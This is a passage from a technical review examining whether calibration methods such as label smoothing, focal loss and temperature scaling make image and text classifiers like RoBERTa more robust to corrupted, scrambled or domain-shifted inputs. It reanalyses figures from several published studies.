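| Label smoothing | 78.9% | 51.7% | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 79.2% | 52.0% | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 79.2% | 52.1% | 2.3% | 13.2% |

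Temperature scaling removed a little under a quarter of the calibration error on corrupted images and label smoothing about a tenth, so most of the error remained with either method. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects for the overconfidence found there, and that correction is far too small when accuracy drops by 27 points. Label smoothing was better calibrated than temperature scaling on clean images but worse on corrupted ones, so ECE on clean images was a poor guide to choosing between them.

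Accuracy on corrupted images stayed within half a point of 52% throughout. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, but label smoothing and AR-AdaLS change the training and could have raised it. In this experiment, better calibration brought confidence somewhat closer to accuracy but barely improved accuracy itself.

An ensemble of five ordinary networks lowered the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.7% to 6.5%, about as much as AR-AdaLS did with a single network. On corrupted ImageNet images, the ensemble was clearly better, with an ECE of 4.2% compared with 6.9% for AR-AdaLS. Smoothing the labels of the ensemble's members lowered the CIFAR-10 ECE further, to 4.6%, but raised the ImageNet ECE to 4.7%. One possible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, so adding smoothing can lower it too far.

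### A calibration penalty that did not help detection

Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, comes closer to varying calibration itself. The relevant chapter shares its title with an earlier paper, *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024). Huang trained networks on CIFAR-100 and added a term to the loss that directly penalises miscalibration. Leaving out a scaling factor, the square of this penalty is

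Σ_i Σ_j (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) κ(r_i, r_j),

where r_i is the confidence of prediction i, c_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and κ is a weight that is large when two confidences are similar. Take ten predictions at a confidence of 0.9. If nine are right, their differences are +0.1 each and the tenth is −0.9, so they add up to zero and so does the penalty. If only six are right, the differences add up to −3 and the penalty is positive. Unlike the ECE with its bins, this quantity varies smoothly, so training can lower it step by step.

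Huang applied the penalty to a standard network and to a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution for each weight and averages the predictions of many sampled networks. The penalty cut the ECE by more than 20% in the standard network and by 50% in the Bayesian one. Huang then tested whether confidence could separate CIFAR-100 images from TinyImageNet images, which served as the OOD data. The penalty did not help. Making it stronger improved calibration and reduced accuracy somewhat, but did not reliably raise the chance of detecting an OOD image, most notably in the Bayesian network. Detection did improve, with or without the penalty, when Huang trained the network to be unsure on a separate set of unlabelled images that included outliers.

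This result covers only one pair of datasets, and the penalty is not one of the three calibration methods discussed so far. It still contradicts the simple expectation, because calibration improved substantially but detection did not.

The improvement under corruption and the failure here are compatible because they involve different kinds of shift. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, distinguish changes of style, such as noise, from changes of meaning, such as new classes. They note that work on calibration concentrates on changes of style, and work on OOD detection on changes of meaning. They also show that the gap between the highest logit and the average logit equals the length of the image's feature vector multiplied by a term that depends on the angles between that vector and the class vectors. In their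 account, a change of style mainly shortens the feature vector, while a new class makes the angles distinguish less clearly between classes. A network may therefore become less confident on blurred photographs but stay confident on objects it has never seen.

### Correlation and cause

A common cause would explain most of these findings at least as well as an effect of calibration on robustness. Pre-training and mixup each change the whole network and improve several of its properties together. Adversarial training acts on robustness first and lowers confidence as a result. Even the correlation that Qin and colleagues found across images would appear if some images were harder to classify than others, because a hard image tends to lie near a class boundary and to receive an overconfident prediction.

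Temperature scaling is the closest thing to a controlled experiment because it changes only the confidence of a trained network. It improves calibration without improving accuracy or resistance to a given change in the input. If a training method such as AR-AdaLS or mixup improves either, the improvement must come from some effect of the training other than better calibration. On corrupted images, temperature scaling does bring confidence closer to accuracy, which is a partial benefit of calibrating on clean data.

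The causal evidence is weaker for ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel got good detection from uncalibrated networks, and Huang improved calibration without improving detection. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing makes confidence worse at identifying a classifier's own mistakes. A particular calibration method may still help with a particular kind of bad input, but given these results, a lower ECE on ordinary images is no reason to expect that it will. Claims about text classifiers need evidence from experiments on text.

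## Scrambled sentences: three calibrated RoBERTa models and their unchanged answers

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary sentences, calibrated it in three ways, and tested each version on sentences they had turned into gibberish. The calibration error fell but the predicted labels hardly changed, so they concluded that calibration does not improve how the model responds to invalid inputs. This seems right for the labels, at least for two of the three methods on the one dataset they report. They did not report the calibrated models' confidence on gibberish, so the question remains open for confidence.

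### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

Their opening example comes from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The premise is "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions", and the hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past". RoBERTa correctly predicts entailment with a confidence of 0.99. It still predicts entailment, with a confidence of 0.97, when the words of the hypothesis are in alphabetical order.

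Sorting is one of nine destructive transformations. Reverse and Shuffle also rearrange the words of a sentence, and Shuffle repeats until no two words that were adjacent in the original are still adjacent. CopySort replaces the hypothesis with a sorted copy of the premise.

Four others depend on how important each word is to the network's prediction. Gupta and colleagues estimate this importance by taking the dot product of each word's vector with the gradient of the loss at that word, which approximates how much the loss would change without the word. They treat the lower-scoring half of the words as unimportant. Drop deletes these words, Repeat overwrites them with one of the most important words, and Replace overwrites them with random words from the vocabulary. CopyOne replaces the whole hypothesis with the most important word of the premise.

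The last transformation, PBSMT (phrase-based statistical machine translation), uses an older type of translation system that works phrase by phrase. Gupta and colleagues trained one system per label. The entailment system, for example, learned to "translate" premises into hypotheses they entail. The systems had little training data, and their output is mostly ungrammatical but contains phrases that tend to occur with the label.

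The table shows the example after each transformation, assuming for Drop, Repeat and Replace that "making", "is", "in", "on" and "the" are the unimportant words. The other columns give the share of outputs that crowd workers judged incomprehensible, and RoBERTa-base's agreement and average confidence on MNLI.

| Transformation | Hypothesis after it | Judged invalid | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
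| Sort | back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the | 94.1% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
| Reverse | past the on back looking in imperative is distinctions certain making | 95.6% | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffle | the looking certain past is in making on distinctions back imperative | 94.2% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| CopySort | crucial distinctions history important in it's make reviewing some this to | 95.4% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
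| Drop | certain distinctions imperative looking back past | 85.8% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Repeat | distinctions certain distinctions distinctions imperative distinctions looking back distinctions distinctions past | 100% | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| Replace | violin certain distinctions Tuesday imperative of looking back copper sixteen past | 91.2% | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| CopyOne | distinctions | 100% | 80.4% | 94.9% |
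| PBSMT | phrases typical of entailed hypotheses, badly joined | 79.9% | 57.0% | 95.1% |

For CopySort and CopyOne, Gupta and colleagues' agreement figures measure how often the classifier predicts entailment, the label that such classifiers tend to choose when the two sentences share words. The other agreement figures measure how often the label stays the same, but that comparison makes little sense here because both transformations discard the original hypothesis.

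### People and classifiers on the same gibberish

Crowd workers found most of the transformed sentences incomprehensible, but only 8% of the untouched ones. PBSMT was the least destructive transformation, since about one in five of its outputs passed as valid.

In a second check, Gupta and colleagues asked workers to label 450 transformed MNLI examples, 50 for each transformation, after reconstructing the meaning as best they could. The workers chose the original example's correct label 35% of the time, compared with 77% on intact pairs. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, the figures were 49% and 83%. Guessing would give about 33% on MNLI and 50% on SST-2.

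RoBERTa's labels for the invalid inputs were far from random. On MNLI, they matched its labels for the intact inputs 72% of the time on average across the nine transformations, and 79% of the time for shuffling alone. On the other four datasets, between 80% and 88% of predictions stayed the same after shuffling. Average confidence fell from 98.3% on intact inputs to 94.6% on invalid ones for MNLI, and only from 98.9% to 98.8% for a set of Quora question pairs.

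Changing the network made little difference. Across eleven models, average agreement on MNLI ranged from 67% for BERT-base to 76% for an older recurrent network, which is designed to process words in order. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had slightly higher agreement than the base versions.

### Three calibrated versions

Gupta and colleagues held out a tenth of the training data to tune the settings. They chose α = 0.1 for label smoothing, γ = 2 for focal loss and T = 3.21 for temperature scaling, then trained the final models on all the training data. Their label smoothing formula is the same as Müller and colleagues'.

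| MNLI | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 87.31% | 86.89% | 86.98% | 87.31% |
| ECE on intact pairs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Agreement, word-order transformations | 82.35% | 81.85% | 80.39% | 81.49% |
| Agreement, gradient-based transformations | 60.65% | 59.51% | 60.32% | 59.18% |
| Agreement, PBSMT | 57.02% | 56.30% | 56.49% | 57.04% |

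Label smoothing and focal loss roughly halved the ECE and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. No agreement figure changed by more than two points. Focal loss produced the largest change, on the word-order transformations, where it closed about 4% of the gap between 82% agreement and the 33% expected by chance.

Temperature scaling is meant only to improve calibration, but it improved it surprisingly little. The temperature of 3.21 is high and may well have overcorrected. Before scaling, RoBERTa's average confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 87%. After scaling, only predictions with an original confidence above 99.9% stay above 87%, so the classifier had probably gone from overconfident to underconfident.

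On SST-2, temperature scaling made calibration much worse, raising the ECE from 0.05 to 0.24. The reported temperature of 3.21 can't explain this. With two labels, it would lower the average confidence from 0.9975 to about 0.87, seven points below the accuracy of 94%. An ECE of 0.24 points to an average confidence of about 0.70, which would require a temperature of about 7. Gupta and colleagues give only one temperature, so either they fitted another one for SST-2 or one of the numbers is wrong. In either case, the problem seems to be how they fitted or applied the temperature, so this result is a weak basis for judging temperature scaling.

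### The temperature column carries no evidence

Temperature scaling never changes a predicted label, so the last column of agreement figures should match the first. Any difference between the two must come from something other than calibration.

Yet the two columns differ, by 0.86 points on the word-order transformations and 1.47 on the gradient-based ones. The first difference seems to come from a mistake in the printed baseline of 82.35. In their appendix, Gupta and colleagues list the baseline's scores for the four word-order transformations as 79.19, 76.91, 79.35 and 90.48. These average 81.48, which almost exactly matches the temperature-scaled figure of 81.49. The overall baseline average they print, 71.7%, also fits the individual scores.

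With 81.48 as the baseline, label smoothing raises agreement on the word-order transformations by 0.4 points instead of lowering it, and focal loss lowers it by 1.1 points instead of 2.0.

The gradient-based row has a similar problem. The baseline averages 65.6% on these four transformations in the main results but 60.65% in the calibration table. Without CopyOne, the main-results average is 60.72%, so the calibration table probably covers only the other three. If the calibrated models' averages did include CopyOne, the right baseline would be 65.6% and label smoothing would have lowered agreement by six points. This seems unlikely, because the temperature-scaled average should equal the baseline and is much closer to 60.7% than to 65.6%.

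Temperature can legitimately affect this row only through the gradient-based transformations, which use the network's own gradients. Scaling the logits changes those gradients, so if Gupta and colleagues generated new inputs for the scaled model, the gibberish was slightly different. That can't explain the word-order row, since sorting or reversing a sentence gives the same result whatever the model.

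The accidental differences, which reach 1.5 points, show how far the figures can move when calibration has no effect. The changes under label smoothing and focal loss are about as large. Gupta and colleagues average the shuffles over five random seeds but don't report the spread across training runs, so there is no good reason to infer a small benefit or harm from any of these figures.

### The missing confidence figures

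For the calibrated models, Gupta and colleagues report only the labels on invalid inputs, although confidence is what calibration methods are meant to change.

For temperature scaling, a short calculation gives an idea of the missing numbers. Suppose RoBERTa gives a scrambled pair 0.95 for one label and 0.025 for each of the other two. The gap between the top logit and the others is log(0.95/0.025) ≈ 3.64. Dividing by 3.21 leaves 1.13, and the new confidence is

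e^1.13 / (e^1.13 + 2) ≈ 0.61.

An intact pair with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 starts with a gap of 4.59. The gap shrinks to 1.43, which gives a confidence of 0.68. The predicted label doesn't change in either case.

The exact values depend on how the remaining probability is divided. If nearly all of it goes to one other label, the two confidences are 0.71 and 0.77. Real inputs also mix very high confidences with moderate ones, so averaging the scaled confidences gives a somewhat higher value than scaling the average confidence. Even so, the average on scrambled MNLI pairs must have dropped a long way from 0.95 towards the ideal of one third.

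The improvement is of limited use because intact pairs lose confidence too. In the calculation, the gap between intact and scrambled text grows from three points to seven, and the intact pair still scores higher. The threshold for rejecting gibberish would have to move from about 0.96 to about 0.65, and in this simple case it would reject the same inputs as before. The classifier also gives intact pairs a confidence of only 0.68, although it gets 87% of them right.

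Label smoothing and focal loss lowered average confidence on intact pairs from 0.98 with ordinary training to at most about 0.93 and 0.92, respectively. These upper limits follow from the models' ECE, because the difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed it. Both methods probably lowered confidence on scrambled pairs too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Training RoBERTa-base on MNLI with label smoothing or focal loss halved its calibration error, but the model still gave scrambled pairs their old labels about as often as before. Gupta and colleagues claim more broadly that none of the three methods improves the response to invalid inputs. That claim goes beyond their evidence on confidence and is probably false for temperature scaling. They then tried other remedies, including a rejection threshold and training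 on invalid text.

### Why the labels survive

Gupta and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on superficial cues, meaning words that happen to go with a label in the training data. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on intact ones. It scored 84.56% on MNLI and 91.97% on SST-2, while the model trained on intact text scored 87.31% and 94.04%. A classifier evidently needs very little word-order information to do well on these datasets.

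This shows that the normally trained classifier could ignore word order without losing much accuracy, not that it does. RoBERTa had also been pre-trained on a lot of well-ordered text before it was given any shuffled examples.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) looked at what the classifiers use instead. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative) on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and kept only examples that a classifier got right, in equal numbers per label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five two-label tasks, 76% to 89% of predictions stayed the same, and average confidence fell by about two points.

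For film reviews, single words explain much of this. Pham and colleagues took reviews that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffles and estimated which word contributed most to each prediction. The review was always positive when that word was in a dictionary's list of positive words, and negative 94% of the time when it was in the negative list. They estimate that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the reviews.

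The classifiers match similar words across pairs of texts. In the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the network's 144 attention heads link words in the question to similar words in the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". (An attention head is a component that determines how much each word draws on each of the others.) Switching off these 15 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 76% on examples the classifier had got right, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97%. Shuffling the question doesn't disturb this matching, because the heads link similar words regardless of their position.

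The insensitivity to word order seems to come more from the tasks than from the pre-trained networks. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) found that two multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words correctly 44% and 33% of the time in intact sentences, but almost never in fully scrambled ones. Larger language models are also sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of models represent the same sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences for one of the two models lowered the similarity score from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer, but the effect grew through the middle of the network.

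CoLA, Pham and colleagues' remaining two-label GLUE task, supports the same reading. The classifiers judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and shuffling the words cut their accuracy from 100% to 51%. They labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which counted as an error for the half that had been grammatical before shuffling. Their average confidence of 95% was justified here, because a scrambled sentence is ungrammatical. These ordinary, uncalibrated classifiers responded to word order because their training had rewarded it.

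*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) adds more tasks of this kind. It studies versions of RoBERTa that other researchers had pre-trained on shuffled text. Such a model lost an average of 3.3 points on GLUE, but 8.1 points on a group of harder tasks. One of these tasks is to work out whom "he" refers to in a sentence such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the words alone don't settle who did the explaining.

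This helps explain why label smoothing and focal loss did not change agreement. They change how strongly each training example affects the network, but not the examples themselves. If "thrilling" predicts a positive label under cross-entropy, it also does under focal loss, and neither loss adds examples in which reordering the same words changes the correct label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar effect in image classifiers, where label smoothing "simply biases the model confidence, like temperature scaling".

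Training that rewards attention to word order makes RoBERTa clearly more sensitive to shuffling. Pham and colleagues first trained the model to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. The share of correct predictions that survived shuffling fell from 84% to 77% on film reviews and from 81% to 64% on a small inference dataset. The changes under calibration were much smaller, at one or two points. With the word-order training, average accuracy on intact text stayed within about a third of a point on film reviews and rose slightly on the other tasks.

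### Is a scrambled sentence really without a label?

Agreement is a good measure only if the transformations remove all information about the label. Gupta and colleagues say the transformations do this, but the training experiment that supports their explanation suggests otherwise. RoBERTa learned MNLI to nearly full accuracy from shuffled examples, which it could not have done if shuffling had erased what the label depends on.

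In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) shuffled the MNLI validation sentences and then searched for the word order to which GPT-2, a language model, assigned the highest probability. BERT's accuracy was 83.7% on the intact sentences, 65.5% on the shuffled ones and 79.4% on the reordered ones. On film reviews, the figures were 91.9%, 80.7% and 86.0%. The reordering used only the words themselves, so the words must hold most of the information needed for the label. However, BERT's accuracy fell by 18 points on shuffled MNLI, which shows that its predictions still depend considerably on word order.

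Some of the transformations also favour high agreement by design. Drop keeps the half of the words that matter most to the network's prediction, so it would be surprising if the prediction changed often. In the example above, a patient reader could still guess that the premise entails "certain distinctions imperative looking back past".

The human results are the best argument on the other side, since the crowd workers did no better than chance. But their 35% pools all nine transformations, including those that leave only a single word or one word repeated many times. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) gave two experts 200 MNLI pairs with both sentences shuffled. One expert chose the original label for 58% of the pairs and the other for 38%. The first expert, at least, could still get some information from the shuffled words. RoBERTa would have scored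 100%, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked shuffled pairs that it labelled correctly.

Sinha and colleagues' best-known finding is that for 98.7% of MNLI examples, at least one of 100 random reorderings led RoBERTa-large to the correct label. This is less striking than it sounds, because random guessing among three labels would almost always hit the correct one at least once in 100 tries. The share of reorderings labelled correctly is more informative. When RoBERTa was right about the intact pair, it gave the correct label to 71% of the reorderings. When it was wrong about the intact pair but right about at least one reordering, it gave the correct label to 38% of them. Its probabilities on the successful reorderings were also heavily concentrated on one label, so its choices weren't random. Sinha and colleagues found similar rates in Chinese and in older architectures.

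It is also unclear what a good classifier should do with gibberish. Gupta and colleagues want random labels. Sinha and colleagues consider two options: random labels, or calling every scrambled pair neutral. On a balanced dataset both would give 33% agreement, so the measure can't distinguish guessing from consistently declining to infer anything. In paraphrase detection, Pham and colleagues regard "not a paraphrase" as the proper way to reject a scrambled sentence. A classifier that gives that answer for 65% of intact pairs and every scrambled one would have 65% agreement, which looks worse than the 50% target even though the classifier rejected all the gibberish.

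If scrambled text does carry information about the original label, a less strict standard than 1/K is to compare confidence with how often the classifier still finds that label. In Pham and colleagues' data, the classifiers were right on about 84% of the shuffled film reviews, with an average confidence of 96%. For the Quora questions, accuracy was 83% and confidence 96%. Across all five tasks, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 to 13 points. The classifiers had got all of these examples right when intact, which raises their accuracy on the shuffled versions. They are therefore overconfident on scrambled text even by the less strict standard, but a confidence of about 0.84 on a shuffled film review would be reasonable, and 0.5 would be too low.

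By this standard, calibration methods could help somewhat on shuffled text, because the models are overconfident on it. The published figures don't include the calibrated models' confidence, so this can't be checked.

### Better calibration and more shortcuts?

One later study suggests that good calibration may even go together with reliance on superficial cues. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three related models on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the three words that contributed most to it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. They report that the better calibrated models relied more on shortcuts.

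Bihani and Rayz compared different pre-trained models, which differ in much more than calibration. They did not calibrate any of them, so even a firm correlation would not show how label smoothing or temperature scaling affects the use of shortcuts. Their definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive review, a word any sensible reader would rely on too.

Much of the reported pattern depends on a ratio, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) divided by the share of predictions that rely on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz take a low ratio as a sign of heavy reliance on shortcuts, but a classifier can also have a low ratio because it is bad at the task. This happened on a dataset of ironic tweets, where BERT and RoBERTa had the lowest ratios (0.55 and 0.40) and the lowest ECEs (0.15 and 0.14). Multiplying their ratios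 by their shortcut shares gives F1 scores of only about 0.39 and 0.34. BERT had the smallest share of shortcut predictions of the five models, at 72%, while the worst calibrated model, DeBERTa, had the largest, at 86%. On a dataset of questions sorted by type, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the worst ECE (0.39), which is the opposite of the claimed pattern.

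The ECE values for SST-2 are hard to believe. They lie between 0.44 and 0.47 for all five models, although the F1 scores work out at 0.90 to 0.95. A classifier that is right 94% of the time could reach an ECE of 0.44 through underconfidence only if it gave nearly every review the minimum confidence of 0.5, which fine-tuned classifiers don't do. Mistakenly using the probability of the positive label instead of that of the predicted label could produce such values. Every confident and correct negative prediction would then count as an error of nearly 1, and with half the reviews negative, the ECE would be near 0.5. Whatever the cause, the ECEs are doubtful for the two-label datasets, which make up half of the study.

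Regardless of the correlation, well-calibrated models can still rely on shortcuts. On a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, and between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on shortcuts by Bihani and Rayz's definition. Words such as "President" usually indicate world news, so a classifier that relies on them can be accurate and well calibrated on articles like those it trained on. That calibration doesn't indicate how well it will do on articles in which those words indicate a different topic.

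## Text from new sources: calibration of BERT and RoBERTa under domain shift

A review from a new website or a sentence pair from a new genre still has a correct label, so researchers can measure both accuracy and calibration on it. Calibration methods for text classifiers get their best results on such inputs. Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. Label smoothing cut the ECE by more than four fifths in one case but made calibration worse in others. Most of these results occur because smoothing lowers confidence by about the same amount on all text, which helps where the classifier was badly overconfident and hurts where it was not.

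### Three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett wanted shifts that greatly reduce accuracy, so they chose three tasks other than sentiment analysis, the usual task for such tests.

- **Natural language inference.** The classifiers trained on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and then faced MNLI, which covers many genres of speech and writing.
- **Paraphrase detection.** They trained on pairs of questions from Quora (QQP) and then faced pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB), which count as paraphrases if they link to the same page.
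- **Commonsense reasoning.** They trained on SWAG, which asks which of four endings best continues a sentence, and then faced HellaSWAG, a harder version that exploits statistical biases in pre-trained models.

The researchers fine-tuned each model twice, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with label smoothing at α = 0.1 (a target of 0.9 for the correct label). They then searched for the best temperature on held-out examples from the training source and applied it to test sets from both that source and the new one. They also report the best temperature for each new dataset, which requires labelled examples from that dataset to find.

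The table gives their results for RoBERTa, with ECE in percent. The accuracy is that of the ordinary model.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary | ECE, in-domain temperature | ECE, label smoothing | Best temperature for this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 91.2% | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 1.16 |
| MNLI (new) | 78.8% | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| QQP (familiar) | 91.1% | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 1.39 |
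| TwitterPPDB (new) | 86.7% | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 2.79 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 82.5% | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 1.10 |
| HellaSWAG (new) | 41.7% | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

On in-domain text, temperature scaling always gives the best calibration, and label smoothing makes calibration three to five times worse. For new text, Desai and Durrett conclude that smoothing is "generally more effective". This is true on average, but only because of HellaSWAG. Across both models and all three shifts, smoothing had a lower ECE than temperature scaling fitted on in-domain data in three cases and a higher one in three. Its average ECE was lower (5.2 against 7.4), but without HellaSWAG it would have been higher (5.9 against 5.0).

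Pre-training mattered at least as much as either method. On HellaSWAG, a small network without pre-training had an ECE of 40.4, compared with 11.9 for RoBERTa before any calibration.

### A drop of about nine points everywhere

One can calculate how far smoothing's built-in bias lowers confidence under Desai and Durrett's convention. If the best of K labels has a true probability p, a network that fits the targets perfectly gives it

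(1 − α)p + α(1 − p)/(K − 1).

For SNLI, with three labels, α = 0.1 and an average p equal to the accuracy of 0.912, the formula gives an output of 0.825, which is 8.7 points too low. The same calculation gives shortfalls of 8.2 points for QQP and 7.7 for SWAG. The measured ECEs were 6.4, 6.1 and 8.8, so the formula itself accounts for most of the calibration error that smoothing introduced on familiar text.

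HellaSWAG is the opposite case. RoBERTa got 42% of the questions right with an average confidence of up to 54%, so its confidence needed to drop by about ten points. The temperature fitted on SWAG was too low to do this. Suppose the classifier gives one ending a probability of 0.80 and divides the rest equally among the other three. The SWAG temperature of 1.10 lowers the 0.80 only to 0.76, while the 2.77 that HellaSWAG required would lower it to 0.45. RoBERTa was nearly calibrated on SWAG, so the need for such a large correction elsewhere could not be seen from the SWAG examples. Smoothing did better because it lowers confidence even when the model is already calibrated on familiar data.

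MNLI lies in between. The ordinary model was at most 3.6 points overconfident, and smoothing probably made it about 4.5 points underconfident. The best temperature for MNLI, 1.25, was close to the 1.16 fitted on SNLI, so the SNLI temperature transferred well.

If smoothing always lowers confidence by about nine points, it improves calibration only when the classifier is already more than about four and a half points overconfident. This rule correctly predicts whether calibration improves or worsens on all six of RoBERTa's test sets.

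Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) provide a more direct test in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, because they report average confidence as well as ECE. They trained RoBERTa and T5 (a model that produces its answer as text) on each of three sources and tested each resulting classifier on two new sources. Two of the test sets, HANS and ANLI, are inference datasets designed to expose shortcuts and to fool models, respectively. The classifier trained on Amazon food reviews was tested on film reviews (SST-5) and tweets (SemEval). The classifier trained on toxic comments from the Civil Comments platform was tested on two datasets of hateful posts. These are the results for RoBERTa.

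| Test set | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, smoothed | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed | ECE, in-domain temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 85.9% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| HANS | 54.2% | 95.1% | 87.0% | 39.7 | 31.4 | 26.7 |
| ANLI | 29.8% | 90.9% | 81.6% | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.6 |
| Amazon (familiar) | 90.9% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 7.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| SST-5 | 70.3% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
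| SemEval | 56.0% | 90.5% | 81.6% | 34.4 | 26.5 | 14.3 |
| Civil (familiar) | 86.9% | 98.2% | 87.7% | 10.1 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Hate Speech | 77.0% | 98.2% | 88.3% | 21.9 | 10.9 | 13.3 |
| Implicit Hate | 62.9% | 96.4% | 86.8% | 32.0 | 24.2 | 21.2 |

Smoothing lowered confidence by 8 to 10.5 points on every set, even though accuracy ranged from 30% to 91%. For T5, the drop was 7 to 10 points. The drop was also similar for right and wrong answers. On MNLI, RoBERTa's confidence fell by 9.5 points where it was right and 8 points where it was wrong. The drop therefore barely depends on how hard the new text is. On ANLI, where RoBERTa did worse than guessing, smoothing removed nine of 61 points of calibration error.

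In this study, the temperature fitted on in-domain data beat smoothing in eight of the twelve tests on new text, counting both models. The difference from Desai and Durrett's results fits the same explanation. These classifiers were already about five to eleven points overconfident on familiar text, so fitting produced a higher temperature, and more of the correction carried over to new text.

New text isn't always harder, either. Chen and colleagues also trained T5 on a difficult sentiment dataset and tested it on an easier one, where its accuracy rose from 78% to 90%. Smoothing raised the ECE there from 4.5 to 5.3, because a smoothed confidence of 85% was too low for 90% accuracy. The in-domain temperature lowered the ECE to 0.8.

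Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a smoothed BERT had a lower ECE on new text than on familiar text, which is odd for a calibration method. This happens because smoothing lowers confidence by a fixed amount, leaving the model underconfident on familiar text. On new text, its accuracy falls closer to its confidence. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between calibration on familiar and on shifted images at every model size it tested.

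### Two results that fit less well

On TwitterPPDB, smoothing reduced RoBERTa's ECE only from 9.55 to 8.91, although a nine-point drop in confidence should have removed nearly all of it. The Civil results of Chen and colleagues show how this can happen. Their smoothed RoBERTa had an average confidence of 87.7% and an accuracy of 87.9%, yet its ECE was 9.5. Some groups of predictions must have been too confident and others not confident enough, and lowering confidence for all of them cannot fix both errors. Desai and Durrett don't report enough detail to show whether the same thing happened on TwitterPPDB.

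The other problem is that the smoothed model's ECE of 2.14 on HellaSWAG, though real, owes a good deal to which questions were in the test. Desai and Durrett split each development set in half and tested on one half. Their appendix reports that RoBERTa answered 59% of the HellaSWAG questions correctly on the other half, compared with 42% on the test half. With about 5,000 questions in each, chance cannot explain this gap, so the halves must contain different kinds of question. The ECEs imply an average confidence of at most 53.6% on the test half and at least 53.3% on the other. If it was close to 53% on both, the drop in confidence that made the smoothed model look almost perfectly calibrated on the test half would have left it about 15 points underconfident on the other half.

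Their results for smoothing and temperature scaling combined are hard to use, because something was probably wrong with how the temperature was fitted for smoothed models. Adding a temperature to the smoothed RoBERTa raised its ECE on SNLI from 6.38 to 8.70. The smoothed model was underconfident, so a temperature below 1 would have lowered the ECE. The fitted temperature must have softened the probabilities further.

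### Why smoothing helped on familiar text in other studies

Smoothing tripled the ECE of RoBERTa on SNLI but roughly halved it, from 0.11 to 0.06, for the RoBERTa that Gupta and colleagues trained on MNLI. Before smoothing, their model had an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 87%, so smoothing could lower its confidence by eleven points before making it underconfident. They set the smoothed target for the correct label at 0.933. A model with 0.933 confidence in every prediction and their smoothed model's accuracy of 0.869 would have an ECE of 0.064, almost exactly what they report.

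Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, also started from overconfident models. They fine-tuned BERT on six topic-classification datasets, and its ECE on familiar text ranged from 6.7 to 11.6. Smoothing lowered the ECE on all six. On newsgroup posts in 15 categories, smoothing reduced it from 9.24 to 4.35, about the same as with temperature scaling (4.42).

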